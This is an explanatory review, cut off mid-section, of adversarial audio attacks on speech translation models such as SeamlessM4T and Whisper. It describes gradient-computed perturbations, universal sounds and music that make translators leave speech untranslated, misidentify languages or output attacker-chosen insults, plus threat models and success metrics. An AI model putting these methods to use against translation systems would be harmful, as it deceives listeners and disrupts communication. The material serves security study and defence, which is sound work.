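# Adversarial Attacks on Speech Translation: Making a Live Translator Output the Wrong Language

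## How automatic speech translation works and how sound can mislead it

Speech translation automatically converts speech in one language (the source language) into text or speech in the language the user wants to receive (the target language). Researchers were building speech-to-speech translators in the 1990s. By 2026 the largest software companies offered live translation in earphones, phone calls and video meetings, and sold it to other firms as a component.

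These translators rely on machine-learning models, which an attacker can mislead with a specially computed sound. The sound can push the output away from what the speaker said, sometimes with a change so small that listeners may miss it. The translator may then output a wrong sentence, or a correct sentence in the source language, which does not help a listener who needs a translation. Both errors follow from the way the models produce text.

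### A French sentence on its way into English

Suppose a French speaker tells an English-speaking colleague "Vous avez très bien fait" ("You did very well"), an example from *When Translators Refuse to Translate* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A microphone measures the air pressure at regular intervals and stores each measurement, called a sample, as a number. Google Cloud, in *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, specifies 16,000 samples a second for its live translation service. At that rate, a two-second sentence becomes 32,000 numbers. The software receives only these numbers, with no label separating the voice from the other sounds in the room.

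A cascaded system translates speech with a chain of separate models. A speech recognition model transcribes the speech in its original language, turning the 32,000 numbers into the French text "Vous avez très bien fait". A text translation model turns that text into "You did very well". If the user wants to listen rather than read, a speech synthesis model then converts the English sentence into artificial speech.

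Engineers can improve or replace one stage of such a chain without changing the others. However, Wu and colleagues note that this design adds delay and lets errors spread from one stage to the next. If speech recognition outputs "Vous savez" ("you know") when the speaker said "Vous avez" ("you have"), the text translation model will translate the wrong words, because it receives only text and cannot check it against the recording. For the same reason, a misleading sound can affect the translation only through the stages that process audio.

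An end-to-end system translates speech with one trained model. Its speech encoder condenses the samples into a much shorter series of feature vectors, lists of numbers that represent the sound. Its decoder turns the vectors into English text without first producing a French transcript. For spoken output, many systems add a vocoder, a model that generates the sound wave.

Speech translation systems differ in how they get from text to voice. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, describe two openly available models. NVIDIA's Canary produces text, which a separate speech synthesis model turns into a voice. In Meta's SeamlessM4T, a decoder writes the English text, and the model uses the internal features from that step to predict "units", short codes for pieces of sound, which a vocoder converts into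 audio. SeamlessM4T therefore produces text even when the user hears only a voice. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control the spoken output by targeting the text.

End-to-end systems have not made the older design obsolete, and a product designer in 2026 could reasonably choose either. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (SEAMLESS Communication Team, 2025) compares the second version of SeamlessM4T with chains that joined Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, to NLLB, a text translation model. It reports scores in BLEU, which measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference translation. For speech in 81 languages translated into English text, SeamlessM4T scored 26.6 and the best chain 22.7. From English into 88 other languages, the best chain was slightly ahead, at 22.4 against 22.2. With spoken output, SeamlessM4T led in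 both directions. The team was testing its own model, though it did publish the one comparison it narrowly lost.

### One token at a time

The decoder does not produce "You did very well" in one go. It produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it produces them in order. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the encoder first turns the audio x into features h, and the decoder then computes

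P(zₘ | h, z₁, …, zₘ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate for token number m, given the audio features and all the tokens before it. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token, appends it to the sequence and runs the decoder again. For the French sentence, and with whole words as tokens, the first step yields "You". The second step has the audio and "You" as its input and yields "did". The third has the audio and "You did", and so on until the sentence is complete. In their evaluation the SEAMLESS team used a more careful variant, beam search, which keeps the five best partial sentences alive at each step instead of one.

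The decoder combines its inputs through attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. Most current language models are built on this type of neural network. Attention assigns each stretch of audio features and each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next prediction. An early token therefore influences everything after it. If the decoder produced "Vous" first instead of "You", every later step would have a French word in its input.

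A multilingual model can write dozens of languages with the same parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and the French recording doesn't indicate which language the listener wants. To get English, the software places a target-language token, a special symbol that specifies the output language, in the decoder's sequence before decoding starts. In SeamlessM4T, this token comes second, directly after a token that marks the beginning. The decoder treats both as though it had already produced them, and every later prediction is conditioned on them through attention.

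If the software puts the token for French in that position and leaves everything else unchanged, the same decoder writes "Vous avez très bien fait". As Wu and colleagues point out, the model then works as a speech recognition system, transcribing the speech instead of translating it. The language token is weighted like any other input, so the token for English makes English words more probable but does not remove French words from the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues stress that the token cannot guarantee output in the target language.

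### Why the same model transcribes and translates

Some models switch from translation to speech recognition when one symbol changes. This design saves money because one model handles many languages. Earlier researchers trained a separate model for each pair of languages. SeamlessM4T accepts speech in 101 languages and writes text in 96, which makes more than 9,000 combinations. Training and storing a model for each would be prohibitively expensive, and none of them could benefit from what the others had learned.

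The other reason is a shortage of training data. A speech translator learns from recordings paired with translations, and many languages have few such pairs. The SEAMLESS team automatically searched 2.5 million hours of raw audio for passages that matched a text or recording in another language, and assembled about 470,000 hours of aligned material in 37 languages. It trained the model on a filtered part of this material, together with data labelled by people or other models. Speech recognition, text translation and speech translation require overlapping skills, so one network can learn from examples of all three. It can also translate between two languages for which it had no paired examples.

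The combined model also transcribes speech well. Across 77 languages, the second version of SeamlessM4T had a word error rate of 18.5 per cent, against 41.7 per cent for the version of Whisper used for comparison. The translator therefore always has a well-trained ability to transcribe the source language, whatever the user has asked for.

### Products in use in 2026

Four products give an idea of what people now use, and of how little outsiders know about most of them.

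Microsoft gives the fullest account of how a speech translation product is built, describing the Interpreter function in its Teams meeting software. For simultaneous interpretation, in which the translation runs while the speaker is still talking, Microsoft describes a cascaded system with cloud processing. The first stage converts speech into English text, the second translates that text into the listener's language, and the third generates a voice, which can imitate the speaker's own. The system detects the spoken language automatically. Microsoft calls the first stage speech recognition, but since it outputs English, it must also translate when the speaker uses another language, such as French. Microsoft does not disclose whether one model or several perform this translation. The technical description does not cover consecutive interpretation, in which the translation follows each speaker's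 turn.

Apple (2025) introduced Live Translation for Messages, FaceTime, phone calls and in-person conversations through its AirPods earphones, with processing on the device. According to Apple's *Translation & Privacy* (2026), AirPods users must first download the languages, and all processing then takes place on the device. Other requests to the Translate app may go to Apple's servers unless both languages are on the phone. Apple also warns customers not to rely on Translate in high-risk situations or where they could come to harm. It does not describe the system's architecture in that document. Engadget's *How do translation earbuds actually work?* describes translation earphones in general as a chain of speech recognition, machine translation and speech synthesis. This may well be true of AirPods, but the article is a press account rather than a statement from Apple.

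Google's current product is Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. In June 2026 the company began to release it in the Google Translate app, in a restricted preview for Google Meet and as a service for developers. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, the model detects more than 70 languages and stays a few seconds behind the speaker. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* (2026), calls it an audio-to-audio model, which suggests that it is not a cascade. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro as its basis. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Google does not specify how Live Translate represents speech internally or whether it produces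 text before it produces speech.

Developers who use the Google service choose the output language through a setting called target_language_code. This resembles the target-language token in SeamlessM4T, but Google does not disclose what the setting does inside the model, so the two may work differently. Another setting controls what happens when speech is already in the target language, and by default the model stays silent. If the model mistook another language for the target language, the listener could presumably miss the whole sentence. Google DeepMind concedes that language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches. The developer service streams audio to a remote session, and Google's announcement does not mention on-device processing for the app.

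OpenAI sells its translator, GPT-Realtime-Translate, only to developers, who reach it through an online interface. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced the model in May, with more than 70 input languages, 13 output languages and a price of 3.4 US cents a minute. Customers include Deutsche Telekom, which is testing it for customer support. The announcement does not describe the architecture or mention a version that runs on a user's own device.

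### How sound can mislead a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong output. Let x be the original recording, here the 32,000 samples of the French sentence. The attacker computes a second series of numbers, the perturbation δ (delta), and adds it to x sample by sample, so the model receives x + δ. The term "perturbation" also covers sound placed before or after the speech.

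Without a limit the task would be trivial, since anyone can drown out a speaker with noise. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), a limit on the size of δ. A common form requires that no single sample change by more than ε. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

Here f is the model, y is the output the attacker wants, and L, the loss, is a number that shrinks as the actual output approaches y. In a preliminary experiment, Wu and colleagues capped the amplitude of δ at 0.01. On the customary scale, where the maximum amplitude is 1, each sample could change by at most one hundredth of that maximum. Such a cap only indirectly limits how noticeable the change is to a listener, since the same δ may be inaudible under loud speech but plainly audible in a pause. Liu and colleagues therefore also used filters to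 confine their perturbation to the middle frequencies and make it harder to notice.

To find δ, the attacker uses the same mathematics that engineers use to train the model, but adjusts the recording instead of the model's parameters. Suppose the attacker wants the decoder to begin with "Vous" although the target-language token specifies English. The attacker's program runs the model on the recording and computes the loss, which is high at first because "You" is far more probable. It then calculates the gradient, which lists, for each of the 32,000 samples, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that sample rose slightly. The program nudges every sample in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats the process. After enough rounds the decoder may output "Vous", but this isn't guaranteed, and a smaller budget makes it harder.

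Tiny changes to the audio can be enough because their effects add up. Assume for simplicity that all 32,000 samples have the same influence on the loss. Random noise raises some samples and lowers others, so most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 179 times the effect of one sample (the square root of 32,000). A computed perturbation shifts every sample in the direction that helps the attacker, so the total is 32,000 times the effect of one sample. Real models are far less regular than this, but the difference explains why good performance in a noisy café is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The SEAMLESS team found the second version of SeamlessM4T about 42 per cent more resilient to background noise than Whisper, but that test used noise that nobody had optimised to mislead the models.

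Before this method was used against translators, Carlini and co-authors used it to make DeepSpeech, an earlier speech recognition model, output a transcription they chose. Many later attacks relied on features of older networks such as DeepSpeech that current speech translation models lack, so research on translators had to adapt the loss and, in part, the form of the perturbation.

In a sample-level attack, the attacker already has the recording, such as a video with a fixed soundtrack, and can compute δ for exactly that recording. In a conversation, the attacker does not know what the speaker will say next and would need a universal attack, which uses a single perturbation meant to work on speech it was not computed for. The program then minimises the average loss over a large collection of recordings, and the attacker tests the result on sentences outside the collection. A universal perturbation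 is much harder to find because the 32,000 adjustments that suit one sentence will not necessarily suit another, which has different sounds in different places.

### What the attacker has to know

The calculation described above requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume this access. The assumption holds for SeamlessM4T because the SEAMLESS team has made the models public for non-commercial use, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and inspect every parameter.

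With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the outputs. No gradient is available, so the attacker has to try many variants and see which bring the output closer to the goal. Liu and colleagues report that such attacks exist against speech recognition, but that the number of queries makes them expensive and easier to detect. The expense may matter less than it used to, since 10,000 two-second trials would cost about $11 at OpenAI's list price if billing follows the length of the audio. Detection remains a risk because OpenAI runs automatic classifiers over the sessions and can halt them, although it describes the classifiers as a check for harmful content and does not mention manipulated audio.

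Ordinary customers of Google's and OpenAI's developer services have black-box access, meaning they submit sound and get back a translation. Apple's translator is harder to classify because, with AirPods, the model runs on a phone that an attacker could buy. The attacker would then have a physical copy of the model, but owning the phone does not by itself reveal the parameters in a form usable for computing gradients.

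## What an attacker wants, what they can reach and what counts as success

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what they know about a system and what they can change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For speech translation, the goal needs to be defined with particular care because researchers have pursued four different results and measured each differently.

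### Four results

A French speaker's colleague expects to read "You did very well", but in an untranslation attack, the attacker makes the translator output "Vous avez très bien fait" in French instead.

A language-confusion attack makes the model misidentify the language being spoken. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tried this on Whisper, which detects the language before transcribing unless the user has specified it. They pushed the detector towards English, Tagalog or Serbian and measured how much the transcript deteriorated.

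A task-override attack switches a model to another task it has learned. Whisper's decoder starts with a token for the spoken language and a token for the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) used sound to turn transcription into translation without changing these tokens. It did not test the reverse, which an attacker would need in order to disable a translator. If that attack worked, the user would see the same French sentence as after an untranslation attack.

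In a chosen-meaning attack, the attacker selects the sentence that the listener receives. Liu and colleagues used insults and reproaches such as "Are you insane?". If the speaker offered praise, the listener would instead read an insult in correct English.

### Loss of service and loss of integrity

In slides published by NIST, Vassilev defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of "timely and reliable access" to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. Wu and colleagues describe the untranslation attack as an attack on availability. Taken literally, the definitions overlap, and the attack also fits the one for integrity, since a French sentence is incorrect output if the user asked for English.

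A practical way to classify these attacks is by whether the listener can tell that the translation has failed. Someone who receives French instead of English knows they have no translation and can look for another way to communicate, but someone who receives "Are you insane?" has no such warning. By this test, untranslation, language confusion and task override mainly deprive users of a service, while a chosen-meaning attack damages the integrity of the message.

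When Olivier and Raj used a language confusion attack on languages with little training data, the model mostly produced a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one. Few readers would mistake that for a translation. But Whisper can also write a fluent sentence in the wrong language, even without an attack. In *BlasBench* (2026), a benchmark for Irish speech recognition, it transcribed an Irish sentence about a bomb exploding outside the governor-general's office as "thank you for listening and have a good day". Irish makes up a tiny part of Whisper's training data, and *BlasBench* attributes such errors to a strong bias towards languages that the model knows better.

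An English speaker waiting for a translation would receive a polite, grammatical and entirely false sentence in the language they had asked for, which is a loss of integrity. Whisper turned another Irish recording, a greeting, into Welsh, and the same listener would notice that failure at once. The classification therefore depends on whether the wrong language is the listener's own.

An attacker may be able to steer a speech translator towards a particular wrong language. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026), researchers edited the language information inside Whisper's encoder so that it pointed to a different language. Whisper picked that language for 28 per cent of the utterances and transcribed them in it. The researchers changed the model's internal features rather than the sound, so this was not an attack of the kind discussed here. But it suggests that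 language confusion directed towards English could sometimes produce a false English sentence, though controlling what that sentence says would be much harder.

Task override can also add content that the speakers did not say and the attacker did not choose. The sound that Raina and Gales computed for Russian speech caused Whisper to begin 167 translations with "however, it is clear that". Without the attack, the phrase appeared in one translation.

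A wrong sentence in the output is not by itself evidence of an attack, because models also make mistakes on unmanipulated speech. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) lists such errors, including "small" becoming "huge" and a quarter past six becoming 4.15. Fixing a target sentence in advance largely removes this ambiguity, because an ordinary error will almost never produce "Are you insane?"

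### Where the sound enters

The attacker's best opportunity is a recording that nobody has uploaded yet, because they can mount a sample-level attack and check the result before anyone else hears it. The attack affects whoever speaks in the recording. Wu and colleagues needed an average of about a minute per sample to attack Seamless Expressive, a relative of SeamlessM4T that preserves the speaker's vocal style. Olivier and Raj needed about 25 minutes to make a medium-sized Whisper model output a fixed sentence. The attacker must finish before the platform processes the file and know which model the platform will use.

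Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give YouTube subtitles as an example. Neither team explains how an outsider would alter a video that someone else uploaded. The simplest way would be to publish a manipulated copy. Liu and colleagues also propose a method that does not require the speech. They generate music that the model translates as the chosen sentence, and the attacker can reuse the same piece in any number of videos or podcasts. A producer could presumably add such a track without knowing what it does.

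An attacker who intercepts audio in transit has less time. Wu and colleagues mention intercepting audio files sent over communication channels. The attacker could hold a voice message for a minute while computing a perturbation, but could not delay a live call that long, because Google's translator stays only a few seconds behind the speaker. A live call would require a universal perturbation prepared in advance. Raina and Gales designed theirs with live audio in mind. It is a single segment, 0.64 to 5.12 seconds long, inserted before whatever the victim says. It would work on anyone using the compromised connection, to the extent that it carries over to new voices and sentences.

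Neither study of speech translation intercepted a stream. It is also unclear how often an attacker would use a perturbation, since someone who can rewrite the stream can also mute it. A perturbation is worth the effort only if the attacker wants the participants to keep hearing normal speech while the translator fails.

An attacker who plays sound from a loudspeaker near the microphone needs no access to the device or the connection. But they can't control the exact samples the model receives, because the room and the equipment change the sound. As with a live call, they depend on a universal perturbation, or on music that works without speech. In the scenario of Wu and colleagues, the attacker plays a short sound after the victim has finished speaking. This works only if the translator is still waiting for the end of the utterance. Liu and colleagues imagine music playing during a conference.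 The sound can affect everyone who speaks into that microphone, including people the attacker isn't targeting.

The long calculation is done beforehand. With Wu and colleagues' standard settings, the program goes through the training recordings 30 times. Each pass through a collection of 1,877 recordings took about 45 minutes, which adds up to more than 22 hours.

### Who needs access to the model

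All four studies use the gradients of the model under attack. Raina and Gales assume white-box access while computing the audio segment, but afterwards their attacker can change only the audio, not the task token. One skilled person could therefore prepare a sound that others play without knowing anything about the model.

Related work suggests that an attacker may not always need the complete model to prepare an attack. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) computes a universal perturbation for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, using only its Whisper encoder. If a company built a translator on a publicly available encoder, an attacker might need only that encoder, unless the company had retrained it substantially.

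An attacker can also build a substitute for the target model. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes how researchers trained imitations of commercial text translators and used them to find inputs that misled the originals. Changing a single input token made Google's text translator output 22°C instead of 102°F. The method has not been shown to work for speech translation, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report an attack computed on one model and tested on another.

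### Outsiders and speakers

The attacker is usually assumed to be a hostile third party. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), for instance, the attacker adds noise to innocent users' spoken commands so that an audio language model no longer recognises them. The speaker wants the system to work, and is a victim along with anyone who relies on the output. If the system outputs a false sentence, listeners will probably attribute it to the speaker.

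Speakers can also manipulate their own audio. Olivier and Raj give the example of users who perturb hateful speech before uploading it so that a filter based on speech recognition misses it. Someone could similarly perturb a video's audio so that its subtitles stay in the source language, leaving foreign viewers and moderators without a translation. This attacker has the original file, as much time as they like and the right to upload the result. The main obstacle is finding out which model the platform uses. Checking whether the file has changed since upload would stop an outsider but not the uploader, who alters it beforehand.

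### How the definition of success changes the rate

Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 86 per cent for one model and dataset. In one of their main tests, Liu and colleagues succeeded in 52 of 60 attempts, or about 87 per cent. These similar rates measure different kinds of success, because one team accepted any output in the source language and the other required a particular meaning. The remaining studies use other measures.

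| Study | Intended result | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Source language repeated | A text classifier identifies the output as the source language |
| Olivier and Raj | Spoken language misidentified | No threshold; they report the word error rate |
| Raina and Gales | Transcription becomes translation | No threshold; they report the average probability that the output is English |
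| Liu and colleagues | Chosen meaning in the translation | The output is similar enough to the target sentence |
| Olivier and Raj | Chosen sentence in the transcript | The output matches the target exactly, and the perturbation is quiet enough |

Wu and colleagues count a partly translated output as a failed attack. In their example, "Tom and Jerry est une série comique d'animation", the speech was English and only the beginning stayed in English. This rule may understate the disruption, since a half-translated sentence can be useless too. But the classifier assigns a single language to the whole text, so a long English sentence with a few German words in it could still pass as English. The classifier also doesn't check whether the words match what the speaker said.

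An attack's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In a preliminary experiment with an older method, Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the first token of the translation had changed. By that rule, changing "Does your arm hurt you?" to "Is your arm hurting?" is a success, although the meaning is the same. When they later checked by hand whether the key information had survived, the older method's success rate was only 28 per cent. They compare this with 85 per cent for the untranslation attack, but that figure presumably measures whether the output stayed in French, because a repeated French sentence preserves all the information.

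Liu and colleagues had to decide when two sentences mean the same thing. "Shame on you" and "you should be ashamed of yourself" share few words, so a word-by-word comparison would be too rigid. They had ChatGPT-4 write six paraphrases of each target sentence and used two measures to score how similar each paraphrase was to the original. The first compares numerical representations of the sentences, and the second estimates whether one sentence implies the other. They used the lowest values among the six paraphrases as the thresholds.

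On the first measure, "Have you no shame?" scores 0.56 against "Shame on you", while a remark about a late bus scores 0.05. The thresholds can therefore separate related sentences from unrelated ones, but a single unusual paraphrase lowers the threshold for every output. A higher average similarity also doesn't always mean a higher success rate. When the team computed perturbations for English and tested them on other target languages, the German outputs had an average similarity of 0.30 and 27 of 60 counted as successes. The Mandarin outputs averaged 0.39, but only 19 of 60 succeeded.

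Under Olivier and Raj's exact-match rule, an attack that produced "Are you crazy?" would fail if the target were "Are you insane?". They also say they accept an attack only if the speech is more than 30 decibels stronger than the perturbation, but they report an average of 26.6 decibels for successful attacks on the largest Whisper model. The published success rate of 82.4 per cent therefore apparently includes attacks that break the 30-decibel rule.

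An average without a threshold can also be misleading. For Russian speech, Raina and Gales's attack switched Whisper's task almost every time, raising the probability of English output from zero to 95.4 per cent. But the translations were much worse than Whisper's normal ones, scoring 16.8 against 40.6 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

### Two studies, one circle of authors

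Only two groups, Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, attack speech translation directly. Their papers have ten authors each, with six in common, and each paper's lead author is the other's second author. Both groups nevertheless claim that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to investigate such attacks.

The overlap limits how far one study can confirm the other, though it does not discredit the results. The teams may share code, habits and assumptions, and both rely mainly on the Seamless models, although Liu and colleagues also tested Canary. Two searches of preprints found no independent replication, but they were not exhaustive, so one may exist. Wu and colleagues have published the material needed to evaluate their attack, which should make it easier for another group to attempt a replication.

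## Why translation models sometimes keep the source language

A multilingual translator picks its words from one vocabulary for all languages, and the target-language token only makes words in that language more likely. Before designing their attack, Wu and colleagues measured this effect on unaltered speech and found that the source language remained a fairly strong alternative. The untranslation attack builds on this tendency. Models also produce the wrong language without an attack, although researchers have rarely measured how often this happens in speech translation.

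### How close the source-language word comes

At each step, the decoder gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since the sum is the same for every token, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits: P(1) / P(2) = exp(s₁ − s₂).

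Wu and colleagues gave SeamlessM4T v2 English speech to translate into French. They first set the language token to English, which made the model transcribe the speech, and noted the most probable token ("Hello" in their illustration). They then set the language token to French and did the same ("Bonjour"). During the translation into French, the correct French token had a mean logit of 15.051 and the English token 7.351, compared with a mean of 1.092 across the vocabulary.

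The French token's logit is 7.7 higher than the English token's, which makes the French word exp(7.7), or about 2,200, times as probable. Greedy decoding would practically never select the English word, and Wu and colleagues accept that users would notice nothing unusual. But by the same calculation, the English word is about 520 times as probable as a token with an average logit. To make the model output "Hello", an attacker has to close a gap of 7.7, compared with about 14 for an average token.

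These ratios are only illustrative because they come from mean logits. If the gap were 2 for half the sentences and 13.4 for the other half, the mean would still be 7.7, but the ratios would be 7 to 1 and 660,000 to 1, and the first half would be far easier to attack.

Comparing "Hello" with an average token is also a weak test, because most of the vocabulary is unrelated to what the speaker said. "Hello" might score well just because it has the right meaning. A better test would include the right word in a third language, such as the Spanish "Hola". If "Hola" scored about as high as "Hello", the model would favour words with the right meaning in any language, rather than the source language in particular. Wu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They also do not mention excluding sentences that begin with a name, where the English and French tokens may be identical and the gap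 zero.

Repeating the measurement for English into German, French into English and German into English, and on Seamless Expressive, gave consistent results. The translations into English are the most informative. Many models tend to drift into English whatever the task, which looks the same as keeping the source language when the speaker is using English. When the speech is in French and the target is English, keeping the source language would instead produce French. The result therefore suggests that a general tendency to output English can't be the whole explanation.

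### Three possible causes

Wu and colleagues attribute the tendency to multi-task training, mixed-language training data and the use of language tokens as prompts. These remain hypotheses, as the team did not train comparable models with and without each factor to test them separately.

According to the model card in *Seamless* (2023), the second version of SeamlessM4T is trained on six tasks, including speech recognition in 96 languages. In training, English speech is therefore sometimes paired with English text and sometimes with text in another language.

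An older experiment lends this explanation some support. *Zero-shot Speech Translation* (2021) describes models trained only on speech recognition and text translation data. When they had to translate speech, they produced the source language, as expected, since every recording in their training data was paired with text in the language spoken. SeamlessM4T did learn from translated speech, so the effect should be much weaker, but it may be stronger for languages with few translated recordings. The logit measurements cannot test this because they cover only English, French and German, which have comparatively many such recordings.

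Mixed-language data are translations that keep some of the original words, for instance because they have no good equivalent. A model trained on them learns that an English word can be correct in a French sentence. This plausibly explains why models keep names and technical terms, but it does not explain very well why "Hello" would score highly when "Bonjour" is available.

One explanation is that the language token influences the output without controlling it. The decoder also receives audio features, which carry information about the language spoken, so in a translator the token may specify French while the audio indicates English. In the Whisper experiment in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, shifting this information towards another language raised the probability of that language's token by 0.20. Equivalent edits in random directions, or towards a third language,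 did not have this effect. However, Whisper was transcribing and chose the language token itself, so the experiment shows that language information in the audio can affect the output, but not that it can override a token set by the user.

### Changing the language and changing the meaning

Wu and colleagues first tried to make the model translate incorrectly, before trying to make it output the wrong language. They used an untargeted attack, which accepts any incorrect output, and adapted the method from one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had used against DeepSpeech. They applied it to 500 French and 500 German recordings, which the second version of SeamlessM4T translated into English.

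The team then used MiniLM, a model that represents a sentence as a list of numbers, to compare the translations before and after the attack. A similarity score closer to 1 means the two sentences are closer in meaning. The mean score was 0.7024 for the French recordings and 0.7097 for the German ones.

Individual examples vary widely in how much meaning they keep. "This is in everyone's interest, not mine" became "It's in everyone's best interest, not mine", which scored 0.826 for similarity and kept essentially the same meaning. "On this occasion, he was made a knight" became "on this occasion, and then the cavalry", which scored 0.415 and lost the meaning. "Bonne is located in Danmas" became "Bonn is located in Damascus", which scored 0.676. The first translation there was already garbled, but the score does not reflect this because it compares the two outputs without checking either against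 the speech.

When Wu and colleagues checked translations from French by hand, they found that the untargeted attack had damaged key information in only 28 per cent of cases, while the attack designed to leave text untranslated had a success rate of 85 per cent. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so an attack that pushes the decoder away from one will often push it towards another. An attack that makes the model leave the sentence in French avoids this problem.

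The two attacks defined success differently, and the comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older, untargeted attack because it stopped earlier. It ended as soon as the first token changed, after 0.66 minutes on average. The untranslation attack continued until a classifier identified the output as the source language or the program reached its limit, which took 2.7 minutes on average. An untargeted attack that continued until the meaning changed might have done considerably better. The 28 per cent therefore comes from one simple attack and is weak evidence of how well meaning can be protected in general.

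### Wrong-language output without an attacker

When a text translation system writes in a language other than the one requested, researchers call the problem off-target translation. For language models in general, they call it language confusion. The language-confusion attack is a different problem, in which a speech model is made to misidentify the language it receives. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a common measure of language confusion called the line-level pass rate, which is the share of responses in which every line is in the requested language.

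Text translators have had this problem for years, at widely varying rates. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) found Russian output when the user had asked for Chinese, and English sentences that were returned untranslated. In the most extreme case, LlaMAX, a translation model based on a language model, failed on 99.89 per cent of sentences from English into Turkish. Standard quality scores can hide such failures. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that one such score, COMET, may be high for a Russian translation when the user wanted Ukrainian.

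Large commercial models did much better by 2025. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested translation into languages that do not use the Latin alphabet and found misplaced Latin characters in 0.67 per cent of responses from GPT-5-Chat, 0.50 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4, but in 5.07 per cent from Qwen3-235B. Newer models have since replaced these. The test is also an imperfect measure of untranslated output, because it counts responses with only one foreign word, and a check based on the alphabet would miss English in place of French.

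Small models are still unreliable. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a text model with 4 billion parameters produced a wrong-language translation or none at all in 2.4–7.5 per cent of cases, depending on the language. When the prompt also included instructions about audience and purpose, the range rose to 4.8–45.5 per cent. Most of these failures were translations into the wrong language, such as Indonesian instead of Javanese. Further training with a larger model as teacher cut the failure rate from 45.5 to 4.0 per cent for Javanese and from 16.5 per cent to zero for Ukrainian, so at least in that model, the problem was largely due to training.

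*OLA* (2026) tested language models on prompts that mixed English and Korean. When the prompt was mainly in English, most errors were responses that started in the wrong language, and the models almost never switched to the right one later. This fits how a decoder works, since every token it produces influences the next. Attackers therefore have a reason to target the first few words of a translation.

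The clearest recent figures for speech come from *OmniTag-LLM* (Farhadipour, Verdini and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten openly available models on recordings from the European Parliament. Each model was asked for a verbatim transcript without being told which language to use. Nemotron-Omni-30B wrote English for up to 45 or 46 per cent of the German and French clips, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 for 41 per cent of the Spanish ones. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni did so in at most 3 per cent of cases. A transcript counted as English if it had at least three common English words and more of them than common source-language words. This test is crude, so the figures are better suited to comparing models than to judging individual clips.

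Farhadipour and colleagues then told the models to use the spoken language and not to translate. Nemotron's word error rate for German fell from 82 to 58 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for English. Some of the remaining errors were simply poor recognition of German, since even before the instruction, the transcripts that did not look English had an error rate of about 64 per cent.

In this failure, the reverse of untranslation, the user wants the source language but gets English. It shows that a speech model can output the wrong language even when explicitly told which one to use, but it doesn't measure how often a translator repeats the source language.

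The evidence for speech translation is less direct. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) examined how four language models, including Gemini and ChatGPT, translated sentences with hesitations and self-corrections. Output in the wrong language was one of three categories that together made up nearly three-quarters of 3,154 annotated passages. However, the models translated written text, and the figure doesn't measure what share of translations had these problems.

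*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) tested 22 speech translation systems and gave the maximum penalty to any output in the wrong language. SeamlessM4T scored 88.6 out of 100 on one standard dataset when translating clean, well-segmented English speech into seven languages. If a wrong-language output scores zero, at most 11.4 per cent of these translations were in the wrong language. The true rate is probably much lower, since ordinary translation errors also reduce the score.

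Wu and colleagues do not report how often the model left their recordings untranslated before the attack, so their success rates include any sentences it would have left in the source language anyway. If the ceiling for SeamlessM4T also roughly applies to their recordings, such sentences can account for only a small part of an 86 per cent success rate.

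## How the untranslation attack works

SeamlessM4T can transcribe or translate the same recording, depending on the language token. Wu and colleagues' attack tries to make the model produce the transcript when it is set to translate. Their program first runs the model on the clean recording with the source-language token and stores the output. It then sets the target-language token, as a user would, and alters the recording until the model's output is close to the stored output.

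This goal takes the attacker little effort to set, because the model supplies a target that fits the speech and nobody has to transcribe the recording or invent a sentence. It is also achievable, because the model already gives source-language words fairly high scores during an ordinary translation. The attacker does need to know the speaker's language and the language the listener has chosen, because the program has to set a token for each.

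### A goal made of probabilities

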